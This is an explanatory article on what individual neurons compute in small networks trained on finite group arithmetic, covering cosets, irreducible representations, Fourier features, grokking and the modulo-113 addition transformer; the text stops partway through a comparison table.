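# What individual neurons compute in networks trained on finite group arithmetic

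## Groups, representations and the small networks trained on them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activations. Much of the detailed work has been on toy problems, and several research teams have chosen the arithmetic of finite groups. A small network receives two elements of a group, such as two numbers to add modulo 113 or two permutations of five objects to compose, and has to pick out the result.

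Small groups are appealing to study partly because researchers can test a network on every possible input. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, note that this kind of brute-force check is intractable in any real-world setting. Mathematicians have also fully described these groups, which gives researchers a catalogue of structures to compare with a network's internals. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, credit the success of toy interpretability projects largely to this sort of ground truth. But a complete description of the task does not determine which algorithm a network uses. For the same architecture and permutation task, Stander and colleagues reached a different account from the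 one Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) had given in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). The set has an identity element e, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse, which combines with it to give e.

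Two small groups serve as examples. The cyclic group of order 12 consists of the numbers 0 to 11 under addition modulo 12, as on a clock face. In this group 9 + 5 = 2, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 5 is 7. The symmetric group S₃ consists of the six permutations of three objects: the identity e, the three swaps (12), (13) and (23), the cycle (123), which sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and the reverse cycle (132). The product ab means "first b, then a". Order matters in S₃, since (12)(13) is (132) but (13)(12) is (123). Groups in which order never matters, such as the cyclic group, are called commutative or abelian.

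A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group. The multiples of three, {0, 3, 6, 9}, are a subgroup of the clock, and H = {e, (12)}, the permutations that leave object 3 in place, is a subgroup of S₃. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element g gives a coset. The cosets of {0, 3, 6, 9} are the set itself, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}, one for each remainder after division by 3. The cosets of a subgroup split the group into pieces of equal size.

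In S₃, the left and right cosets of H can differ. The left coset (13)H is {(13), (123)}, the permutations that send object 3 to place 1. The right coset H(13) is {(13), (132)}, the permutations that send object 1 to place 3. So left cosets of H sort permutations by where they send object 3, and right cosets sort them by which object they send to place 3.

A subgroup is normal if its left and right cosets coincide. Every subgroup of a commutative group is normal. In S₃ the subgroup {e, (123), (132)} is normal, and its only other coset, left or right, is the set of three swaps. H is not normal. With g = (13), gHg⁻¹ is {e, (23)}, the permutations that leave object 1 alone. Subgroups related in this way are called conjugate. They have the same structure but can have different elements. The three subgroups of S₃ that each fix one object are all conjugate, while on the clock g + H − g is always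 H. A right coset of one subgroup can be a left coset of a conjugate subgroup, which matters for permutation networks. For example, the set {(13), (132)} above is a right coset of the subgroup fixing 3 and a left coset of the subgroup fixing 1.

### Groups written as matrices

A homomorphism is a map f from one group to another that preserves the operation, meaning that f(ab) = f(a)f(b). Taking the remainder modulo 3 is a homomorphism from the 12-hour clock to a 3-hour clock. The sign of a permutation, which is +1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number, is also a homomorphism, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

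A homomorphism whose target consists of invertible matrices is a representation. It maps each group element g to a matrix ρ(g) and turns composition into matrix multiplication, so ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). The obvious representation of S₃ uses 3×3 matrices that permute the coordinates of a vector. It splits into two smaller representations, one on the line of vectors with three equal coordinates, which every permutation leaves unchanged, and one on the plane perpendicular to that line. A representation that cannot be split any further is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

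S₃ has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every permutation to 1, and the sign irrep sends each permutation to its sign. The standard irrep comes from that perpendicular plane. If the three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two cycles are rotations by 120 degrees and the swaps are reflections, each a 2×2 matrix. The entries of these matrices depend on the choice of axes. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses complex axes that make the matrices of the identity and both cycles diagonal, but the irrep is the same. The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, does not depend on the axes, and as a function on the group it is the irrep's character.

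| Irrep of S₃ | Matrix size | Character at e | Character at the swaps | Character at the cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1×1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1×1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2×2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

For an irrep with real d×d matrices, the character never exceeds d, and it equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Chughtai and colleagues base their account of the permutation networks on this fact because it gives a score that peaks at the right answer.

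On the clock (addition mod 12), the complex irreps are the twelve functions exp(2πikx/12), each a 1×1 matrix, where the frequency k runs from 0 to 11. Network weights are real numbers, and over the reals the frequencies k and 12 − k combine into one two-dimensional irrep for k = 1 to 5. This irrep rotates the plane by 30k degrees for each step of x. Its matrix entries are cos(2πkx/12) and ± sin(2πkx/12), and its character is 2cos(2πkx/12). Frequencies 0 and 6 remain one-dimensional irreps, the constant 1 and the alternating sign (−1)ˣ.

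Some frequencies assign the same matrix to different hours. Frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so it takes a single value on each coset of {0, 3, 6, 9}, and 1 o'clock and 4 o'clock get the same matrix. Frequency 5 gives all twelve hours different matrices and is equivalent to frequency 1 after relabelling the hours. Modulo a prime such as 113, every frequency except 0 is like frequency 5 in both respects, because the group's only subgroups are {0} and itself.

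### The task and the network

In the composition task, the network gets a and b and has to predict c = ab. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, describe this as filling in the blanks of an operation table, much like a Sudoku. The network receives each element as a bare symbol, encoded as a one-hot vector with one position per group element, a 1 in that element's position and 0 everywhere else. This encoding doesn't indicate that 5 is next to 6 or that (12) is its own inverse. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is therefore the same task for the network as adding numbers modulo p − 1, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

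Chughtai and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer, and Stander and colleagues copied it. (Power and colleagues, and the best-known study of addition modulo 113, trained small transformers instead.) A left embedding matrix turns the one-hot vector for a into 256 numbers, and a separate right embedding does the same for b, because ab and ba can differ. A linear layer maps the combined 512 numbers to 128 hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. An output matrix converts the 128 activations into one logit, or score, per group element, and the highest logit is the prediction. Training uses 40% of the table, with weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

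This simplifies a good deal. Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so each embedding matrix and its half of the linear layer multiply out into a single matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each group element. A one-hot input does nothing except select a column. What neuron i adds up, then, is one number looked up for a and one looked up for b. Writing these as Lᵢ(a) and Rᵢ(b), and the neuron's output weights as Uᵢ(c), the whole network becomes

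logit(c | a, b) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(c) · ReLU(Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b)).

Wu and colleagues write their networks in the same form, plus a bias for each c. The value inside the brackets, or either half of it, is the pre-activation. A neuron is therefore three functions on the group, L, R and U, and there is nothing more to it. For permutations of five objects that makes 360 numbers per neuron and 46,080 for all 128, down from about 142,000 raw weights, with no change in any output. (The factored form may still affect training. Chughtai and colleagues suspect it of favouring solutions that use few irreps.)

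To illustrate the formula with a made-up neuron on the clock, let L(a) = (−1)ᵃ and R(b) = −(−1)ᵇ. If a is even and b is odd, the sum is 2. If both are even or both are odd, it is 0, and if a is odd and b is even, it is −2, which ReLU cuts to 0. So the neuron is active only when a is even and b is odd, which makes a + b odd. With U(c) = −(−1)ᶜ, it then raises the logits of all odd answers and lowers those of the even ones. A second neuron with the same U and the signs of L and R reversed covers the other case with an odd answer, where a is odd and b is even. When the answer is even, both neurons output 0 and leave the logits unchanged. Favouring even answers in that case requires either a bias of (−1)ᶜ on the logits, much as in the sign circuit that Wu and colleagues describe, or two more neurons that are active when a and b are both even or both odd. All of this determines only the parity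 of the answer, so other neurons must distinguish between answers of the same parity.

### Grokking

Networks trained on these tables often memorise their training examples long before they start to answer unseen ones correctly, a delay that Power and colleagues named grokking. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. That run had no weight decay, so the delay does not depend on it, but on permutations of five objects weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace grokking to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights. They could produce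 grokking on images, language and molecules, and remove it on algorithmic data, which suggests that it is not specific to group tables. The network also changes gradually before its test accuracy jumps. Chughtai and colleagues tracked this on permutations of five objects by measuring a network's loss with the general solution isolated and again with it removed. Memorisation took about 2,000 passes through the data. The general solution then formed gradually up to about pass 87,000, while test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell only after that, as the memorised solution disappeared. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had finished this process and had perfect test accuracy, reasoning that such networks have often formed cleaner circuits.

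### Why Fourier functions turn up

Nobody tells the network about sines and cosines, yet on cyclic groups L, R and U usually end up looking like them. The algebraic reason has to do with translation. Treat a function on the clock as a list of twelve numbers. Translation by a replaces f(x) with f(x + a), which slides the list round the circle. For most functions the result is a different-looking list. For fₖ(x) = exp(2πikx/12) it is

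fₖ(x + a) = exp(2πika/12) · fₖ(x),

the same function times a number. With these twelve functions as the basis, all the translations become diagonal matrices at once. In real terms, a shifted cosine is a mixture of the cosine and sine of the same frequency, and no other frequency gets involved.

This matters for the task because addition is translation. The input b is a spike at position b, and the correct output is the same spike shifted by a. The forum post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition modulo 113 algorithm* describes this as convolution, which combines a spike at a and a spike at b into a spike at a + b, and points out that the Fourier basis is essentially the only one that diagonalises all convolutions simultaneously. Up to a constant, the Fourier coefficient of a spike at a is exp(−2πika/12) at frequency k. Multiplying it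 by the coefficient for b gives exp(−2πik(a + b)/12), the coefficient of a spike at a + b. In the Fourier basis, addition therefore becomes twelve independent multiplications, one for each frequency.

For a group like S₃ no basis can do quite as well. Diagonal matrices commute with one another and translations by (12) and (13) do not, so they cannot all be diagonal. The matrix entries of irreps are the next best thing. Since ρ(ax) = ρ(a)ρ(x), each entry obeys

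ρᵢⱼ(ax) = Σₘ ρᵢₘ(a) ρₘⱼ(x).

Left translation therefore mixes each matrix entry only with entries in the same column of the same irrep. Translations become block-diagonal matrices, with d×d blocks for an irrep of dimension d, and irreducibility means that these blocks cannot be made smaller. For a cyclic group, all the complex blocks are 1×1, and the result is the ordinary Fourier transform.

This shows that such functions are convenient, but doesn't prove that training will find them. He and colleagues prove a result about training for a network with the same three functions per neuron, but with x² as the activation instead of ReLU and the complete table as the training set. With probability one over the random starting weights, L, R and U each lose every component except one irrep shared by all three (together with its complex conjugate, where that is different). The proof applies to an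 approximation of the loss that is accurate while the logits are small, and training on the complete table leaves no unseen examples to grok. For an irrep with real matrices, the resulting L(x) is proportional to uᵀρ(x)v for two fixed vectors u and v. The matrix ρ(x) moves v, and L(x) is proportional to how far the result points along u. On a cyclic group, this is a cosine with some phase. Wu and colleagues had already found in 2024 that in permutation networks, such vectors come from finite sets that the matrices permute among themselves. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks with polynomial activations and finds that they acquire irreps one at a time, in an order set by how the inputs encode the group. For ReLU networks trained on 40% of the table, the evidence that neurons settle on single irreps comes from measurement.

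### Every function is a sum of matrix entries

The measurements rest on a theorem, the finite case of the Peter–Weyl theorem: the matrix entries of a group's complex irreps, each scaled by √d, form an orthonormal basis for all functions on the group. The count works out because the squares of the irrep sizes add up to the number of elements. For S₃ that is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. For permutations of five objects it is 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120. (Real irreps of the clock break the rule of squares, because a rotation matrix has four entries and only two independent ones, but their sines and cosines still supply twelve basis functions.)

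Any function on the group, even random noise, can be written exactly as a combination of irrep entries, so it is uninformative to say only that a neuron's weights decompose into irreps. The decomposition can be informative if it needs only a few irreps. Random weights are spread across all the irreps, and each irrep has an average share of d²/|G|, where d is its dimension and |G| is the number of elements in the group. For the four-dimensional standard irrep of the permutations of five objects, that is 16/120, or about 13%. In the trained network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed, that irrep's share of the left embedding was 93%, far more than random weights would produce, and nearly all of the remainder belonged to the sign irrep.

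Even a high concentration leaves the interpretation open, as a function on S₃ shows. Let f(g) be 1 if g leaves object 3 in place and 0 if it does not. This is a membership test for the subgroup H, and it is constant on the cosets of H. Now let u be the unit vector from the centre of the triangle to corner 3. Then

f(g) = 1/3 + (2/3) · uᵀρ(g)u,

where ρ is the standard irrep: if g fixes corner 3 the product uᵀρ(g)u is 1, and otherwise it is cos 120° = −1/2, which brings the total to 0. Apart from the constant, f lies entirely in one irrep. A researcher who plotted it by coset would find two clean levels, one who took its Fourier transform would find a single irrep, and both would be right about the function. Which description fits the way a network uses it depends on R, U and the other neurons as well.

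## How a neuron's activations are plotted over a group

The simplest picture of a neuron's input weights L or R is a line plot, with the group elements along the horizontal axis and L(x) or R(x) as the height. The activation depends on both inputs, so it needs a heatmap with a row for each a, a column for each b and a colour showing the value of ReLU(L(a) + R(b)). Both plots require an order for the group elements. Permutations have no natural order, and plotting numbers in their usual order can completely hide the pattern.

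### Relabelling the clock

On the 12-hour clock, a wave of frequency k turns by 30k degrees per hour. Take a neuron of frequency 4 with L(x) = cos(120x° − 30°). Its values are 0.87, 0 and −0.87, repeated four times, so in clock order the plot is a sawtooth. If the hours are sorted by the cosets of {0, 3, 6, 9}, the same twelve numbers form three flat steps. (Without the shift of 30 degrees, two of the steps would have the same height, −0.5, and the plot would show only two levels.)

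The frequency-5 cosine, cos(150x°), is not constant on those cosets and looks jagged when the hours are plotted in clock order. Placing hour x at position 5x modulo 12 turns the plot into one smooth cosine.

| Position on the axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour, usual order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
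| Value | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Hour, relabelled | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Value | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

Multiplying the hours by 5 preserves addition, since 5(a + b) = 5a + 5b, so the relabelled hours still add like a clock. Only four relabellings do this (multiplication by 1, 5, 7 or 11), out of about 479 million ways to order twelve hours. A random list is therefore very unlikely to become a clean cosine under any of them, whereas sorting the hours by value would turn any list, even random noise, into a smooth slope.

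*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) uses this relabelling to compare neurons of different frequencies. For a frequency f that shares no factor with n, the relabelling steps round the group in jumps of d, the inverse of f modulo n, which gives the neuron frequency 1. The formula printed in the paper gives frequency f² instead, which works for 5 on the clock because 5 × 5 = 1 modulo 12, but fails in general. The paper plots pre-activation against a, with b held at 5, for one neuron from each of three kinds of network trained on addition modulo 59. After relabelling, all three curves are single cosines.

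McCracken and colleagues also compare a neuron of frequency 11 on groups of 66 and 67 elements. Since 11 divides 66, the neuron takes one value on each of six true cosets, and remapping collapses each coset to a single point. Since 67 is prime, there are no such cosets, and the remapped neuron's activation changes gradually from one element to the next. They call a run of neighbours on this remapped circle an approximate coset.

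Remapping has to be done separately for each frequency. The order that smooths frequency 5 on the clock makes frequency 1 jagged, so no single axis suits a network that uses both. A Fourier spectrum avoids this problem by using a bar chart to show how much of a function belongs to each frequency. Remapping only rearranges the bars, so a spectrum with a single tall bar still has one afterwards. The spectrum does depend on the group operation that the researcher assumes, as multiplication shows.

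### Multiplication in the wrong order

The nonzero numbers modulo 7 form a group under multiplication, and every one of them is a power of 3. Starting from 3⁰, the powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. With rows and columns in that order, the multiplication table is:

| × | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
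| **6** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **5** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

When the numbers 1 to 6 are ordered as successive powers of 3 modulo 7 (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), each row of their multiplication table is the row above it moved one step to the left, as in a table of addition modulo 6. The exponent, called the discrete logarithm, turns 6 × 5 = 2 modulo 7 into 3 + 5 = 2 modulo 6. A neuron with one clean wave in this order has the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5. In the order 1 to 6, the same neuron's values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.

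The forum post *Minor interpretability exploration #1* reused the published code for analysing addition modulo 113 and retrained the network on subtraction and multiplication. Subtraction produced the same "clock" algorithm as addition, which treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. For multiplication, the Fourier spectrum looked random at first and became uniform late in training, and removing any frequency hurt performance. The post concludes that multiplication uses no Fourier algorithm, but neither the post nor its comments mention reordering the numbers by powers of a generator. The results were consistent across reruns, but reruns that keep the numbers in the same order cannot reveal a problem with that order.

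Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) similarly observed in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that their multiplication networks used all frequencies equally, with a bias towards cosines over sines.

A network with a few clean waves in logarithmic order should have a flat spectrum in ordinary number order. Such a wave has the form exp(2πik·log x/(p − 1)), where p is prime, k is nonzero and below p − 1, and the value at x = 0 is set to 0. By a classical result on Gauss sums, its Fourier coefficients in number order have size √p at every frequency except 0. Removing any one ordinary frequency therefore damages every such wave a little. The cosine bias may have a similar origin. Waves with even k take the same value at x and −x, so they consist only of cosines in number order, and a network that happened to favour even k would show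 the bias.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, applied the reordering to a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113, with zero left out. No frequency stood out in the embedding in number order, but frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 did in logarithmic order. (Frequency 56 is half of 112, so it alternates in sign and separates the squares modulo 113 from the non-squares.) In logarithmic order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency, compared with none in number order. The choice of generator doesn't matter, because replacing 3 with another only relabels the frequencies. Nguyen found sparse spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113. Across random seeds at 113, about 80% of networks showed the mechanism, and the rest are unexplained.

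The reordering had already revealed structure in a model without neurons. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples. After each round, they rescaled the inputs according to which features had affected the predictions. They plotted the resulting feature matrix, which has a row and a column for every possible value of each input. The matrix had visible stripes for addition modulo 61. The matrix for multiplication had no obvious structure until they reordered its rows and columns by the discrete logarithm, which revealed the same stripes. Networks with one hidden layer and x² as the activation gave matching plots.

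No single order works for a composite modulus. Modulo 165, some numbers have no multiplicative inverse, so the full table is not a group. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, sort the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Each class is a group with its own identity element. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers that share the factor 3 with 15 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their identity is 6, and in the order 6, 3, 9, 12 they multiply as 0, 1, 2, 3 add modulo 4. Chen and colleagues reordered their transformer's embedding within each class and then took a separate Fourier transform for each. In each of the five larger classes, a subset of the frequencies accounted for over 94% of the energy. Chen and colleagues left out the three smallest classes, which have four, two and one members, because they have too few frequencies for concentration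 to be informative.

### Sorting permutations by cosets

For permutations, the useful orderings come from subgroups. Suppose a neuron on S₃ has L(g) = 2 if g leaves object 3 in place, 0 if g sends it to place 1, and −2 if g sends it to place 2. L is then constant on the left cosets of H = {e, (12)}.

| How the axis is sorted | Order of the permutations | Values of L |
|---|---|---|
| Left cosets of H | e, (12), (13), (123), (23), (132) | 2, 2, 0, 0, −2, −2 |
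| Right cosets of H | e, (12), (13), (132), (23), (123) | 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0 |
| Even permutations, then odd | e, (123), (132), (12), (13), (23) | 2, 0, −2, 2, 0, −2 |

Only the first order shows the three blocks. In the last order, the activations look like a wave that repeats every three steps because of the arbitrary way the permutations are listed within each half.

The two axes of a heatmap can need sorting by cosets of different subgroups. Stander and colleagues describe neurons on permutations of five objects where L is constant on the right cosets of the subgroup fixing object 1, and R is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup fixing object 5. Each subgroup has five cosets of 24 permutations. If the rows are sorted by these right cosets and the columns by these left cosets, the 14,400 cells form 25 solid blocks. In alphabetical order, the cells of each block are scattered over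 the grid.

A histogram split by coset doesn't require the elements within each coset to be ordered. The researcher picks a subgroup, gives each coset a colour and plots how often each value of L occurs. Stander and colleagues first noticed the pattern in such a histogram, for a subgroup of order 20 with six cosets. After 100,000 training steps, the neuron was strongly negative on one coset, while its values on the others were spread out. By 130,000 steps, it had almost exactly one value per coset.

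Stander and colleagues found it difficult to tell by eye which subgroup a neuron followed, so they scored all 156 subgroups by how little the neuron's activations vary within each subgroup's cosets. With so many candidates, even random weights will match some subgroup better than the others, so the score needs a baseline.

### Embeddings on two axes

Another common plot shows each group element as a point. In a network with 128 neurons, element x has the 128 coordinates L₁(x) to L₁₂₈(x). Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points spread out most, and the plot projects the points onto the top two.

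If one frequency dominates, its cosine and sine span a plane and the points lie on a ring. On the clock, joining the points of a frequency-5 ring in the usual order of the hours draws a twelve-pointed star, while joining them in the order 0, 5, 10, 3 and so on draws a plain ring. Frequency 4 gives three dots with four hours on each. When several frequencies are about equally strong, principal components can mix them, and the plot is then a tangle even if every neuron is a perfect cosine.

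### The translation test

The correct answer depends on a and b only through their product, and whether some quantity inside the network does too can be checked without a picture. Replace a with ag and b with g⁻¹b. The product stays the same, since (ag)(g⁻¹b) = ab, and every pair with the same product can be reached this way. So a quantity Q(a, b) depends only on ab exactly when

Q(ag, g⁻¹b) = Q(a, b) for all a, b and g.

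For addition, this means raising a and lowering b by the same amount. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of online notes on the modulo-113 transformer, gives the example of the inputs (8, 0) and (4, 4). A quantity that depends only on the sum should have the same value for both. On a heatmap with suitably ordered axes, a quantity that passes the test is constant along the diagonals where a + b is fixed. For permutations there may be no such diagonals, but the numerical test works however the elements are ordered.

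A single cosine neuron fails it. Write x = 2πka/n and y = 2πkb/n, and let the pre-activation be

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x + y)/2) cos((x − y)/2).

The test holds x + y fixed and varies x − y, which changes the second factor. On the clock with k = 1, the pairs (0, 0), (3, 9) and (6, 6) all add up to 0, but their pre-activations are 2, 0 and −2. After ReLU, the activations are 2, 0 and 0.

No other choice of L and R would help, because a neuron of this form can pass the test only if its activation never changes. For every answer c, the average of L(a) + R(b) over all pairs with ab = c is m, the mean of L plus the mean of R, because each a and each b occurs once. Suppose the activation depends only on ab and is positive for some answer. The pre-activation must then be constant over that answer's pairs, so it equals m, and m is positive. If the activation were zero for some other answer, all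 of that answer's pre-activations would be zero or negative, and their average, m, could not be positive. So every answer has the activation m.

A sum of neurons can depend only on a + b even when the individual neurons don't. The made-up parity neuron on the clock, active only when a is even and b is odd, gives 2 for (0, 1) but 0 for (1, 0), though both pairs have the same sum. Its mirror image is active only when a is odd and b is even, and adding the two gives a value that depends only on whether a + b is odd or even. With cosine neurons, more than two must be added, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found something similar in the modulo-113 transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they combined the hidden layer's activations using the weights that feed the logits and got close approximations to cosines and sines of a + b.

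In logarithmic order, Nguyen's heatmaps show diagonal stripes, which Nguyen takes as evidence that the neuron computes a periodic function of log a + log b. But cos x + cos y is zero along diagonals in both directions, so its heatmap is a lattice of diamonds that is easily mistaken for stripes. The 85% threshold may not separate the two cases either, since both cos x + cos y and cos(x + y) involve only frequency k. The argument above doesn't rule out Nguyen's reading, because attention in a transformer can mix the inputs before they reach the neuron. Measuring how much the activation varies along each diagonal would distinguish the two cases, but Nguyen doesn't report this. The claim that the network as a whole adds logarithms does not depend on what single neurons do.

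Mallinar and colleagues measured something close to this. In a network with one hidden layer, the block of their feature matrix that links the two inputs has entries Σᵢ Lᵢ(a)Rᵢ(b). Their "circulant deviation" sums the variance along each wraparound diagonal of this block and divides the total by the sum of the block's squared entries. A value of 0 means every diagonal is constant, which is also true of a matrix with the same number in every cell. The deviation fell steadily during a stretch of training in which test loss did not improve.

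They also tested whether this structure helps networks learn. Before training, they mixed the one-hot inputs using a random matrix with constant diagonals, reordered by the discrete logarithm for multiplication. Trained on 17.5% of the table, networks given these inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks given plain one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000. So the constant-diagonal pattern makes the task much easier to learn, even when the values on the diagonals are random.

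### Training a network that is easier to draw

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) changed the training so that the network's structure would be visible directly, without a search for the right view of the finished network. The method, brain-inspired modular training, gives every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training loss for each connection, equal to its length times the absolute size of its weight. Every 200 steps or so, it also swaps neurons within a layer if that shortens the connections. Each neuron keeps its weights when it moves, so the network's outputs don't change. Most weights shrink until they are too faint to see in a drawing of the network.

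For addition modulo 59, the drawing showed three separate modules. The embeddings in two of them formed rings that were visible without principal component analysis, and those in the third formed a bow tie in three dimensions. Removing one module cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to voting, although losing one voter would not normally change the result of a majority vote.

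For permutations of four objects, only nine embedding neurons stayed active, yet accuracy was 100%. One of the nine gives the sign of the permutation. The others have values close to 1, −1 or 0, and Liu and colleagues matched them to subgroups or cosets. They drew the group as a Cayley graph, a diagram with a dot for each permutation and arrows for multiplication by either of two chosen permutations, and marked the dots where a neuron is active. This avoids lining up the permutations on an axis. Two neurons had patterns that were closed under one kind of arrow, and four others had similar patterns in different positions.

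One of the nine neurons is the sign, which belongs to a different irrep from the group's representation by 3×3 matrices and is not a combination of those matrices' entries. So the main text can't be right, as it stands, that representation theory predicts exactly nine neurons because the matrices have nine entries. This explanation also conflicts with the paper's appendix, where the best attempt to write the nine neurons as linear combinations of the matrix entries left 56% of their squared size unexplained, with the same result from 100 random starts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network combines several representations.

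The penalty also shapes what the network learns, so a clean drawing is stronger evidence about networks trained this way than about ordinary ones. Follow-up work tested the method on other tasks. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied it to recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on 20 simple cognitive tasks from animal experiments, and found modules of neurons that were close together and shared a function. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on handwritten digits and reported that an automated search found sparser circuits in less time.

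## Addition modulo 113 in a one-layer transformer

Much of the research on these networks builds on a single case study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). In it, Nanda, Chan, Lieberum, Smith and Steinhardt trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, worked out its algorithm from the weights and used that algorithm to study grokking. Nanda and Lieberum had posted an earlier version, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022.

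### The network

The transformer's input is a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into 128 numbers. Four attention heads then collect information at the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of information from a and b, with weights that depend on a and b. The result goes into 512 ReLU neurons, and two further matrices turn their activations into 113 logits.

Nanda and colleagues simplified this in two ways. The heads give only 0.1% to 0.4% of their attention to the equals sign, so a head's weights on a and b add up to almost exactly 1. They also ignored the skip connection, which carries information past the neurons straight to the output, because removing it raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ but didn't change the accuracy. Without it, the neurons produce the logits just as in the networks with one hidden layer. The transformer differs from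 those networks before the ReLU, where attention can multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b.

The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 steps, with the full training set used at every step and strong weight decay. It soon answered every training example correctly. Test accuracy stayed low for most of the first 10,000 steps and then rose to nearly 100%.

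### From periodic plots to an algorithm

The first clue was visual. Lieberum noticed that activations in the network were periodic. On a heatmap over a and b, the attention weights of one head repeat with frequency 35, and the activations of one neuron repeat with frequency 42. A Fourier transform was the natural next step. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable size in the embedding matrix, and five of those also dominated the output weights: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these the key frequencies. (The later parts of the network make little use of the sixth, for no known reason.)

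As functions of a and b, the logits consisted almost entirely of 20 components, each the product of a sine or cosine of a and a sine or cosine of b at the same key frequency. Such products appear in the angle-addition formulas of trigonometry, which suggested the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues call Fourier multiplication. Nanda had not expected this algorithm and arrived at it from the weights.

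Write ω for 2πk/113, where k is a key frequency. The embedding is a lookup table, so it can supply cos ωa, sin ωa, cos ωb and sin ωb directly. The network then combines the four values according to the addition formulas:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the numbers 9 and 5 correspond to angles of 270 and 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. For 9 + 5, the formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which correspond to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because a full turn around the clock changes neither the cosine nor the sine.

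The output weights then compare this angle with every candidate answer c:

cos ω(a + b − c) = cos ω(a + b) · cos ωc + sin ω(a + b) · sin ωc.

For any given c, cos ωc and sin ωc are fixed numbers, so this step is a weighted sum that an output matrix can compute. The value is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. The network then adds these scores over all five key frequencies. Only the multiplication of functions of a by functions of b needs a nonlinear operation.

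### Why one frequency is not enough

A single cosine already peaks at the right answer, but only just. On the clock, frequency 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its two neighbours 0.87. Frequency 5 has the same problem with the hours five steps away. Their errors fall in different places, so adding the two helps:

| Distance of c from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
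| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
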